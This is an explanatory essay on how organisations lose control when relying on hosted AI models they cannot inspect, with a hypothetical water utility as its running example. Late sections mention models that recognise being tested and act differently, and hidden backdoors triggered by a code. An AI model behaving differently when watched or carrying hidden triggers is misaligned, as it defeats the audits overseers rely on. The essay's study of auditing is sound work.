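# Dependence on outside AI that organisations cannot inspect: security, control and critical infrastructure

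## What it means to depend on AI that someone else runs

An external AI provider is a company that develops or hosts an AI model for other organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Most of their customers use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The customer sends it text or files over a network and receives an answer. Companies and public bodies use such models to write software, search records and answer letters, and increasingly to run, investigate and defend their computer systems.

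Does a bank or power company still control the work a model does if it cannot examine the model and another firm can alter or withdraw it? The answer matters most for critical infrastructure, the services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, finance and communications.

A hypothetical regional water utility supplies about 400,000 people from two treatment works and some sixty pumping stations. Its monitoring software raises several hundred alerts a day, far more than its three-person security team can read carefully. The team therefore bought an application that sends each alert to a hosted model and sorts it according to the model's reply. Most alerts go to an archive, some wait until morning, and a few trigger a call to the duty officer.

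The pumps and their controllers are operational technology, which the US standards institute NIST defines as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment". *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, repeats this definition. The utility's email, billing and alert-sorting application are on a separate business network.

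### One request, layer by layer

At 2:10 a.m., someone logs in from an unfamiliar address to a workstation that engineers use to program pump controllers. A few minutes later, an unknown script runs on the workstation and the monitoring software raises an alert.

The application picks this up without anyone typing a request. It gathers the alert, an hour of log entries, the text of the script and the line in the equipment inventory that describes the workstation. It adds standing instructions on how to sort alerts and sends everything to the provider. The utility can read everything at this layer, because the application runs on its own servers and keeps a copy of what it sends and receives, and it can also turn the application off. The team sets the queues, but the firm that sold the application writes the standing instructions and can revise them in an update.

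The provider also sets guardrails, which make a model or service refuse, reroute or limit requests that look risky. Some are refusals that the developer trains into the model. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two products with the same capabilities, of which only Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests.

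According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these classifiers check everything that goes into the model, including files and search results, so content that no person typed can trigger a block. This matters especially for security work, because the script in the utility's alert may well be malware, and the application has pasted it into a prompt.

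When a classifier flags a request, the service either blocks it or passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic's own apps show the user a notice when this switch happens. An application that uses the programming interface (API) gets no substitute answer unless its developer has set one up. Instead, it receives a response with the standard HTTP success code and a field giving the reason the model stopped. An application that checks only the code could mark an alert as handled when it wasn't. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, at its launch in June, weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying users. Anthropic now lists that category among those that visibly switch to another model.

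Only the provider can change its guardrails. When it relaunched Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Customers can apply to a trusted access programme, in which a provider relaxes guardrails for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. In OpenAI's programme for security work, approved customers must also turn the setting on before the guardrails loosen. Sorting alerts should seldom need such an exemption. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* counts triaging security issues as permitted work, but requests for exploits or penetration testing may go to an older model.

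The model itself sits behind the filters. It consists of a very large set of numbers (its parameters), which the developer fixed in training, and the computation that turns an alert into an answer. The provider chooses which version to offer and when to retire it. The utility has black-box access, meaning that it can only send inputs and read outputs. The provider keeps white-box access, the ability to examine the parameters and internal computations.

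Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe further grades of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which it picks its next word. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results. They also point out that a tester with black-box access cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. If the utility gets a vague answer about the script, it may be unable to tell whether a filter or the model made it vague.

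An organisation cannot inspect a model by asking it to explain itself. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. It allows conversational questions such as "why did you do that?", but the reply is just another output.

The last layer is the cloud, meaning the data centres and machines that run the model and store copies of requests. The provider may own or rent them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Customers can apply to have their content excluded, but OpenAI decides who qualifies and reserves the right to make particular models ineligible later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the same 30-day period for the company's most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers may open material that automated systems have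 flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do so.

A provider's own suppliers can also cause a customer to lose service. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as archived online by ConductAtlas, allow Anthropic to suspend service if one of its vendors cuts off something it needs to serve the customer. Anthropic accepts no liability for the resulting losses.

The location of data is a separate matter from access to it. Data residency is a requirement or promise to store, and sometimes also process, an organisation's data in a given country or region. OpenAI offers regional storage in ten places, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but processes requests within the region only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Its commitment does not cover "system data" such as account details and usage statistics. By default, Anthropic may route traffic to countries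 in several parts of the world, and it stores data in the United States. Keeping data in one country also does not determine which countries' laws apply to it. CISA warns that a foreign company answers to its own government and may have to follow directions that go against the customer's interests.

### Three arrangements

The utility could buy the same model through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells other firms' models through its Bedrock service, and customers manage access, settings and logging from their own cloud accounts. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the model provider's software into separate accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates, although customers often describe the model as running "in our own account". The provider cannot enter those accounts or read the prompts that pass through them.

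For Anthropic's Fable models, AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Customers who forbid retention keep their data private but cannot use the models, since Amazon Bedrock rejects their requests. AWS can also suspend a customer's access to any model for breaking the terms or failing to answer its enquiries, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Under a different offering, Claude Platform on AWS, the retained data goes to Anthropic, so product names are a poor guide to who holds the data.

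The remaining option is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. An organisation can self-host such a model by running it on computers it controls, and the developer then has no part in daily operation. AWS notes, for example, that a standalone copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, processes data locally and has no link to its developer's data collection. The download gives the organisation white-box access, but usually not the training data or internal test results. The organisation also has to find the hardware and the people to run the model.

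| | Hosted model | Provider's model in the customer's cloud account | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The provider | The provider issues versions; the cloud company installs them | The organisation |
| Who can change the guardrails | The provider | The provider and the cloud company | The organisation, though trained-in refusals remain unless it alters the model |
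| Who can read the logs | The organisation, and the provider within its own rules | The organisation and, for some models, the cloud company | The organisation |
| Who can switch it off | The organisation, the provider and the provider's suppliers | The organisation, the cloud company and, by withdrawing the model, the provider | The organisation |
| What the organisation can examine | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs | Parameters and internal computations as well |

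Providers have begun to propose arrangements that fall between the first two columns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a scheme in which stored prompts stay on infrastructure the customer controls, while automated systems search them for signs of misuse. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but does not see the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement, in which the customer's own staff review the flags.

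Customers who join these schemes hold the logs themselves, but the provider still runs the detection, and the live filters stay in place. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out an interim offer of zero retention for eligible customers, but it states that the company's classifiers still apply to all traffic and that the company may change or withdraw the offer.

### Four abilities, and three ways to lose them

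Effective control of a system means being able in practice to know what it does, decide what it may do, and stop or replace it in time.

Seeing what an AI system does means establishing what it did, what material it used and, as far as possible, why. Much of this is ordinary record-keeping. CISA advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to give the AI an identity in those logs that clearly distinguishes it from human users and other machines.

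Deciding means setting the limits of what the system may do. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) calls having the final say over these limits "operational sovereignty" and distinguishes it from data sovereignty, which concerns where data is stored and how others treat it. Bianco, who writes for Cisco, a seller of security products, had in mind cases like the one at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where a hosted model refused to help investigate a break-in in July 2026.

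Stopping the AI is often the easiest part. The utility can revoke the application's credentials in a minute, without the provider's agreement. Stopping AI that is built into a supplier's equipment is less simple, and CISA recommends contracts that specify when AI features can be disabled and give the operator the power to disable them.

Replacing an outside AI system is harder than stopping it, because the work has to continue. The organisation needs an exit plan, which is a tested way to move the function to another provider, in-house systems or manual work. If a utility shuts down the model that reviews its alerts in the middle of the night and has no replacement, the alerts will pile up unread.

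All four abilities depend on how much time the organisation has. A provider that explains an odd result within ten working days may be quick enough for a misfiled invoice, but the utility may have only an hour to act if an intruder is at the pump workstation. The same contract can therefore leave an organisation in control of one function but not another.

Control may fail in three ways that call for different remedies. One is poor investigability, which means the organisation cannot obtain enough evidence to establish what its systems did and why. For example, a team may know that the model archived an alert but be unable to find out why.

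Exposure is a separate risk. Because the organisation's data passes through a provider, others may be able to see it, take it or obtain it by legal order. This may happen while the model works perfectly, and the organisation may never find out.

Access can also be interrupted when an organisation needs the service. The cause might be an outage, a suspended account, a withdrawn model or a filter that refuses one particular request while the service otherwise works normally.

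Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Keeping logs in-house reduces exposure but doesn't prevent requests from being refused. An organisation that hosts its own model can keep every prompt on its own systems and still get an answer that none of its staff can explain.

### What the water utility can and cannot see

The utility's AI model cannot send commands to the pumps. Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. CISA places language models typically at the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and it prefers designs that send data out without giving the AI lasting access back in. The utility has followed this advice by using a one-way link that copies log entries out of the pump network and lets nothing in. The AI can still put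 an alert in the wrong queue, in which case the one person who might have acted on it would not be woken.

The team can read every prompt its application sent and every answer it received, along with the time, the model's name and any stated reason for stopping. It can also send Tuesday's alert again, but, as CISA notes, engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so a different answer on Wednesday reveals little about what happened the first time.

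The team cannot see the model's parameters, its internal computation or the classifiers' rules. If a filter changed on Monday night, the team has no direct way to know unless the provider announces it. The team also cannot check for itself who has opened its stored prompts, which contain pieces of the equipment inventory and network diagrams. CISA singles out such data as having lasting value to attackers. The utility has no contract with a second provider, so if the model stops responding, the duty officer goes back to reading the alerts one by one, which the team last did in full two years ago.

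## Theory: when dependence becomes loss of control

Suppose the water utility's provider updates a classifier, and the application starts receiving refusals for alerts that contain scripts. The utility's contract does not mention classifiers. Economists studied this kind of problem decades before hosted models existed, starting from the observation that no contract can cover everything.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

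Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights listed in a contract from residual rights, which cover every use of an asset that the contract leaves out. Residual rights belong to the asset's owner. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract does not cover a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

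Grossman and Hart's formal model has two dates. At the first, two firms sign a contract and make investments that are too complicated for the contract to specify. At the second, circumstances have become clear, and each owner chooses how to use its assets or gives up that choice in return for a payment. They assume that bargaining at the second date costs nothing and that both firms know the same facts, so the firms always agree on the best use of what they have built. Ownership affects how they divide the gain, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

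Neither assumption holds for the utility at 2:10 a.m. It cannot negotiate with the provider while an intruder is on the pump workstation, and the provider knows far more than the utility does about the classifier. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that when something obstructs renegotiation, residual rights affect the size of the gain as well as its division. The utility could lose the whole value of the analysis, even though both companies would have agreed a day later that the utility should have received it.

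This argument is mainly about the ability to decide what a system may do, but it also applies to the ability to inspect it. Grossman and Hart assume that a company can audit an independent supplier as thoroughly as its own subsidiary, though they concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. This matters for hosted models because, if the contract does not mention access to the parameters, the provider keeps that access.

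*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the others and the machines, whereas an outside customer can only "fire" the entire supplier. The utility is a customer, so it cannot keep the model and drop the classifier.

Hart and Moore use the example of a yacht to show how this affects investment. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper's and the tycoon's agreement. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the cost, so the chef does not invest. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef does not need this particular skipper's agreement. An equal two-way split then gives the chef 120, so the investment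 is profitable.

The same arithmetic can apply to the utility. Say it could spend 100 on test cases and staff training that would make its alert sorting worth an extra 240. If the application's seller and the model's provider can each later demand a third of that gain, by raising prices or threatening to leave, the utility would keep only 80, so it doesn't spend the 100. It then lacks the tests and skills it would need to judge the model's answers or manage without the model. A contract that fixed prices for several years would weaken this effect.

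One criticism of this theory is that it overstates the power of ownership. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that it implicitly assumes perfect enforcement of residual rights, although measuring an asset's many attributes and enforcing rights over them both cost money. A hosted model provider's promise not to read prompts is therefore worth less if the customer cannot check it. Similarly, an organisation that runs a model in-house gains the right to decide how to use it, but may still lack the knowledge to decide well.

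### How a free choice becomes a tie

Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, asks why some purchases need elaborate contracts and others hardly any. Standard goods cause little trouble because a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. Problems arise when one side invests in equipment or skills that would be worth much less with any other partner. Many suppliers may compete for the original contract, but the buyer and the chosen supplier are then largely stuck with each other. In an example Oliver Hart gave UBS, any of a country's power companies could build a plant beside a coal mine, but once one has, the mine has to deal with that company.

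The utility's investment consists of prompts, thresholds for waking the duty officer, and the team's sense of which answers to distrust. Williamson considers such human investments less obvious than physical ones and in many ways more interesting. He borrows an example from Michael Polanyi, who watched a factory in Hungary fail for a whole year to produce a single flawless light bulb with an imported bulb-blowing machine. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian factory did not know how to run its own. A team that moves its prompts to a new model may face a milder version of the same problem.

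This threatens the ability to replace the model, and the threat grows as more of the utility's work comes to rely on it.

Williamson's theory needs some adjustment here because his categories describe what the supplier invests. In his cases, buyer and supplier depend on each other, since a supplier that has built special equipment for one buyer also loses if the deal collapses. A model provider builds almost nothing for a single water utility and would lose only one account, so the utility has less bargaining power than Williamson's typical buyer.

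Williamson also traces the danger to opportunism, which he defines as self-interest seeking "with guile". Without opportunism, he argues, a general promise to behave responsibly would be enough to fill the gaps in a contract. This is too optimistic for a service that applies the same guardrails to many customers. A provider may tighten a classifier in good faith to stop criminals and still leave the utility without an answer.

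Buyers have some choice about how dependent they become. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) notes that a buyer can redesign a product to need fewer specialised features, with some loss of performance. The utility could keep its prompts plain, avoid functions that only one provider offers, and save old alerts with known outcomes so that it can test a replacement. Williamson also lists disclosure and auditing among the commitments that make risky exchanges acceptable.

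Williamson reports that researchers had published more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, with broadly supportive results. These results are good evidence for the general mechanism, but the tests all predate hosted language models, so they cannot show how strongly such models lock in customers.

### Hubs that can watch and cut off

Theories of ownership and transaction costs concern the relationship between two companies. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) examine the networks that connect many companies and the governments with power over those networks. They argue that global networks tend to become lopsided because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected, so most traffic eventually passes through a few hubs.

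Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send one another payment instructions. In the early 1970s, the First National City Bank of New York was developing its own messaging system and hoped to sell it widely. Competing banks feared becoming dependent on it, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative. It carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks avoided depending on a rival but unintentionally created a single point where governments could apply pressure.

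A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also deny others use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Watching others through a network and excluding them from it both require few hubs, physical or legal jurisdiction over those hubs, and domestic institutions capable of using that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman test this by comparing two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies met all the conditions and could both watch and exclude. On the internet, the United States could make its technology companies hand over data but lacked adequate legal means to make them cut other countries off. The argument does not extend to the oil market, which has too many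 sellers for anyone to control it from a single point.

Farrell and Newman write about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence for any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, so a company can qualify. The panopticon effect is a form of exposure for the utility, which loses its say over who reads its prompts. The chokepoint effect threatens the utility's ability to replace the model in time, because someone else chooses when the service ends. Even an unspoken threat can weaken the utility's power to decide, if it accepts new terms for fear of losing access.

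A model provider is only partly a hub in this sense. A bank cannot usefully leave SWIFT on its own, because the banks it needs to reach still use it. The utility can change providers without consulting any other utility, which makes models look more like oil. But Farrell and Newman also attribute concentration to increasing returns to scale, and these apply to models, which cost a great deal to develop and much less to supply to one more customer. And if all the leading providers answer to the same government, a customer that switches between them remains within that government's reach, which matters most to organisations in other countries.

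### Putting numbers on an outage

These theories explain when and how a customer can lose control. They cannot show how often this happens, since a company or government may hold a strong position for decades without using it. Ordinary outages are easier to quantify. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the method and do not describe any actual service.

Suppose the utility reaches its model through a cloud company's platform, and the application must first obtain credentials from a login service. The model is available 99.5% of the time, and the cloud platform and login service 99.9% each. If alert sorting needs all three and they fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs:

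A = A(model) × A(cloud) × A(login) = 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.993

A year has 8,760 hours, so expected downtime is (1 − A) × 8,760, or about 61 hours. The model is unavailable for a fraction u = 0.005 of the year, which accounts for about 44 of those hours.

The utility now adds a second model provider with the same availability, and the application switches between the two instantly. If their failures are independent, both are down for a fraction u² of the year, which comes to 0.2 hours, or 13 minutes. But some failures may hit both providers at once. If β is the share of each provider's downtime that comes from such shared failures, the time without any model is approximately:

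U = βu + [(1 − β)u]²

With β = 0.2, this gives 0.001 + 0.000016, or about 9 hours a year. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

| Arrangement (all figures assumed) | Hours a year without a model | Hours a year without alert sorting |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 44 | 61 |
| Two providers, independent failures | 0.2 | 18 |
| Two providers, a fifth of failures shared | 9 | 26 |

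The result is very sensitive to β. If one failure in 200 is shared, shared failures cause as much downtime as separate failures that happen to coincide. Two providers might rent computers from the same cloud company or rely on the same faulty software. When one provider fails, its customers may also overload the other. With either arrangement, the cloud platform and the login service account for about 17.5 hours of downtime, because both models depend on them.

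The calculation treats a model that refuses a request as available. Refusals may be much more correlated than outages, since two providers that both want to stop malware writers from using their models may block the same script. For such requests, β would be close to 1 and a second provider would add almost no protection.

Averages also don't show how long each interruption lasts. Sixty-one hours a year could mean a little over an hour each week, which the duty officer could cover by reading alerts, or a single outage of two and a half days. The formula doesn't account for an intruder who waits for an outage or causes one.

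### Electricity, processors and clouds

A water utility cannot inspect the power stations that run its pumps, the processors in its servers or the data centres that hold its billing records, yet few people would say it has lost control of its water supply. Anyone who argues that a utility loses control by depending on an AI model it cannot inspect has to explain why the model is different.

Economic theory offers a good case for leaving AI development to specialists. Williamson expects buying to be normally cheaper than making when transaction costs are negligible, partly because a supplier can pool demand from many customers. Hart and Moore's model also supports specialist ownership. If one large party's investment matters far more than that of any one of many small parties, the large party should hold all the control rights, because dividing them among the small parties would barely increase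 their investment. A model developer with thousands of customers fits that description fairly well.

The utility's alternative is also poor. Three people who each work 40 hours a week, one at a time, cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, before holidays and illness. A service that is down for 61 hours a year is available for far more of the time. A large provider may also protect stored data better than a three-person team could.

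The usual reply is that electricity, processors and cloud services are more standardised, easier to substitute and more stable than AI models. This is most convincing for electricity, because the utility can measure voltage and frequency at its own switchboard without needing to know how the power station works. It has no comparable way to check the model, because an analyst takes about as long to check whether an alert is in the right queue as to sort it by hand.

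However, electricity is harder to replace than the reply implies. A pumping station usually cannot connect to a different grid when its own fails, so operators install diesel generators. The equivalent backup for alert sorting would be a second model, or staff who still practise reading alerts.

Processors fit the reply less well because few companies make them, and software built for one family may need substantial work before it runs on another. Standardisation can also spread a weakness. Spectre, a design flaw that researchers disclosed in 2018, affected processors from several manufacturers. But a processor stays in the buyer's building and keeps working if its maker stops selling it, a protection that a hosted model does not offer.

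The reply largely fails for cloud services. These services differ from one company to another, moving between them can be slow and expensive, and the cloud company can change a service or suspend an account. Someone who accepts that dependence for billing and email cannot consistently reject hosted models just because an outsider runs them. Still, one important difference is that a cloud computer can run the customer's own program, which the customer can read, test and copy to another machine. The provider of a hosted model supplies the judgement itself, and the customer has no copy to move elsewhere.

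Models can also be less unusual than the reply implies. The utility could send a plain English prompt to another provider within a day, and several models might sort routine alerts equally well, so for that task a model may be nearly as easy to replace as a standard commodity. A model used to analyse live malware is harder to replace if only a few models are good enough and all of them have guardrails that may block the work.

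The comparison therefore shows that organisations can control some things they cannot inspect. It is much less reassuring when a customer cannot easily check the output, the supplier can change the product after the sale, and no tested substitute is ready. A customer that relies on specialists also needs someone on its side who can recognise poor work, which nuclear regulators require and call being an "intelligent customer".

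Even an excellent specialist can create a risk that no single customer notices. If 100 utilities run their own alert systems, and each system is down for 100 hours a year at random times, then on average about one utility is without its system at any moment, and its neighbours can lend it staff. If all 100 move to a single provider that is down for 44 hours a year, each utility has less than half its former downtime, but all of them have to read alerts by hand during the same 44 hours, and none has staff to spare.

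## What can be learned about a model from outside

An intelligent customer has to judge a supplier's work, so it needs evidence. The water utility's team can learn useful things from its stored prompts and answers, such as whether the service has changed since last month. Answering other questions requires access that only the provider can grant.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues set out which inspection techniques each level of access allows. An auditor who can only query the model can give it test questions, try by hand to provoke bad answers, or use a program to search for them by trial and error.

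Output probabilities make each query more informative. Suppose the model archives a certain alert with probability 0.91 one month and 0.74 the next. An auditor who can see the probabilities would notice the change at once, while one who sees only the chosen queue would need about 80 answers from each month to have a four-in-five chance of noticing it.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. Auditors use it to look for dormant abilities, because safety training may suppress an ability without removing it.

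An auditor with access to a model's parameters can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the answer, and use this to guide an automated search for failures. The auditor can also study the internal computations behind an answer. Neither requires giving the auditor a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

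Company records let an auditor trace a fault to the training data or to a developer's decision, and see the results of the developer's own tests.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What the water utility could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test sets; search for failures by trial and error | How often the model sorts known alerts correctly |
| Output probabilities | Compare the model's confidence across dates or services | Whether the model has shifted, from far fewer queries |
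| Fine-tuning | Bring out dormant abilities | Whether a model that refuses to analyse a script is able to |
| Parameters and internals | Calculate which inputs cause failures; study the computation | Which parts of an alert most affected its queue |
| Records of training and operation | Check data, internal tests, changes and incidents | Whether a filter changed on Monday night |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sees more value in queries than Casper and colleagues do. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence from the system itself rather than from a description of it. Auditors can easily repeat such tests and use them on models of any design, with less risk than deeper access brings. The two works differ mostly in emphasis, since both accept that queries alone cannot answer some questions.

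In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues instead that examining a finished model is too late and too narrow, however deep the access. Some of the worst risks arise while a developer uses a model internally, before release, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it now works as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. But its point about procedures applies to the utility. The provider's business practices determine who can open the utility's stored prompts, and testing the model won't show who has that access.

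### Checking which model answers

A company that hosts someone else's model can save money by altering it. One common method is quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model needs less memory. A host may also substitute a smaller model or get a setting wrong, and in all these cases the customer still receives fluent answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. They ask whether the answers from a service could have come from the same model as the answers from a trusted copy. In the basic version they take 25 prompts and collect an average of ten answers to each from both sources, or 250 from each. They compare answers to the same prompt in pairs and count the positions where both have the same token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. Then they calculate:

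D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are answers from the service, k is the number of positions at which two answers match, and E is the average over pairs. Statisticians call D the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a trusted answer and a service answer match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources run the same model, all three averages should be about equal, so D should be close to zero.

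To test whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can split all 500 answers at random into two piles and recalculate D, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 250 answers from each source, it detected the median alteration 77.4% of the time. At that rate, someone who ran two independent tests and acted if either detected a change would miss only about 5% of such alterations, but would nearly double the rate of false alarms. The team was more careful with commercial services, repeating each test on ten samples, lowering the threshold to 1%, and flagging a service only if at least half the tests rejected it.

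In summer 2024, Liang and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company. The endpoints came from nine companies, and each served one of four Llama models whose parameters Meta had published. Eleven deviated from Meta's versions. Perplexity failed every test, and Amazon Bedrock had the next most failures. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, does. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang declared that he had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

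A flagged service is different, but not necessarily worse. On a coding test, the size of the deviation accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed.

The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied hosts that do try. A host can send some requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one, so that the combined output looks more like the real model's. It can also recognise well-known test questions and use the real model for those. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the host can instruct it to give a false one. When the team trained classifiers to distinguish quantised models from the originals by their text, accuracy stayed at around 50%, no better than chance.

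Cai and colleagues also found that the two-sample test rarely detected quantisation in smaller models. Its success rate was usually close to 5%, which is its false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same test worked well against most forms of quantisation. A customer should therefore try the test on a known alteration before relying on it.

Output probabilities gave Cai and colleagues stronger evidence, but not every provider supplies them. In March 2025, seven of the eleven services they surveyed returned at least some probabilities, while Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius returned none. Providers can also withdraw such information, and several restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities.

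Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove to an outsider which software they are running. The provider has to install them, so the customer cannot adopt this check without the provider's help. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would need no such hardware, but they are still far too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model.

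Research in 2026 has concentrated on relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, comparing a relay's answers with those of the official service. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 checks on genuine services. On six commercial platforms it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, mostly ones that advertised expensive proprietary models. Sixteen checks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, which would produce about five false alarms among 28 endpoints. The seven results therefore justify investigation but do not prove fraud.

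*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the two-sample test to three unofficial resellers. One reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed measurably from those of OpenAI's own versions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

Other work addresses more elaborate forms of substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of traffic a reseller diverts to another model. It also cites evidence that training can make a weaker model imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also studies traffic split between models, using a benchmark of 16 models from ten families. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) extends auditing to the amount of reasoning a service performs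 before it answers, which customers often pay for but cannot see.

### What the water utility could test

Most of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which the utility does not have. The model's parameters are secret, so the provider's own service is the only reference. If the utility buys through a cloud platform, it can compare the platform's answers with the provider's. It can also compare the service with the same service at an earlier date, as Gao and colleagues suggest.

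On the day it accepts the application, the team could pick 25 old alerts, send each one ten times and save the answers. Repeating this every month would take 250 requests, or $5 a month at an assumed two cents each. A large D would show that something had changed since the first day, provided the team had kept its own settings the same.

This test can detect changes that may not matter, such as a new style of explanation. To find out whether the model still sorts alerts correctly, the team would do better to send it 250 old alerts with known outcomes, once each, and count the mistakes. If the model used to get 95% right, a fall to 90% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance variation.

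Refusals are simpler to track. Every morning, the team could send the model the same set of alerts containing scripts and record the stop reason returned for each. If a filter changed on Monday night and began to block them, the team would know on Tuesday, even if the provider had not announced the change.

The team would still have to work out who caused a change. If it sends the same prompts directly to the provider, without the application, and the change disappears, the application's seller has probably altered the standing instructions. If the change persists, the cause is on the provider's side, but the team can't tell whether it was the model or a filter that operates without notice. The tests also disclose information, because old alerts contain parts of the equipment inventory. The team should replace real names and addresses before it sends the same material to an outside company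 every month.

The tests measure how the service behaves over many requests, so an investigator cannot learn from them why the model made a single decision, such as archiving one alert at 2:10 a.m. A daily test could show that the service was behaving normally on the days before and after, which would narrow the possible explanations but not establish the cause.

### Hidden behaviour and unreadable numbers

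Any set of test questions covers a tiny part of what a model might receive. A model could handle every ordinary alert correctly but archive any alert that contains one particular ten-character code, and it would pass every test that lacked the code. Casper and colleagues list such backdoors among the failures that black-box methods do not reliably detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model's trainer can hide some behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will find. The proof is not evidence that any particular provider has done this, but it means that a long record of good answers cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

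A utility that ran an open-weight model itself could confirm that the file had not changed, keep one version for as long as it liked, and rerun the model on an earlier alert under nearly identical conditions. It could do all this without the developer's permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists its assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It marks those of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement" and lists those of GPT and Claude models as partnerships.

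The utility still could not find the reasons for a decision by reading the file. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that another programmer can follow, but training produces a model's parameters by adjusting billions of numbers until the answers improve, and no one assigns a meaning to any of them. An inspector can usually learn nothing from a single number, because each answer depends on a great many of them together. The utility could see every multiplication that led the model to send an alert to the archive and still have no explanation that the duty officer could use.

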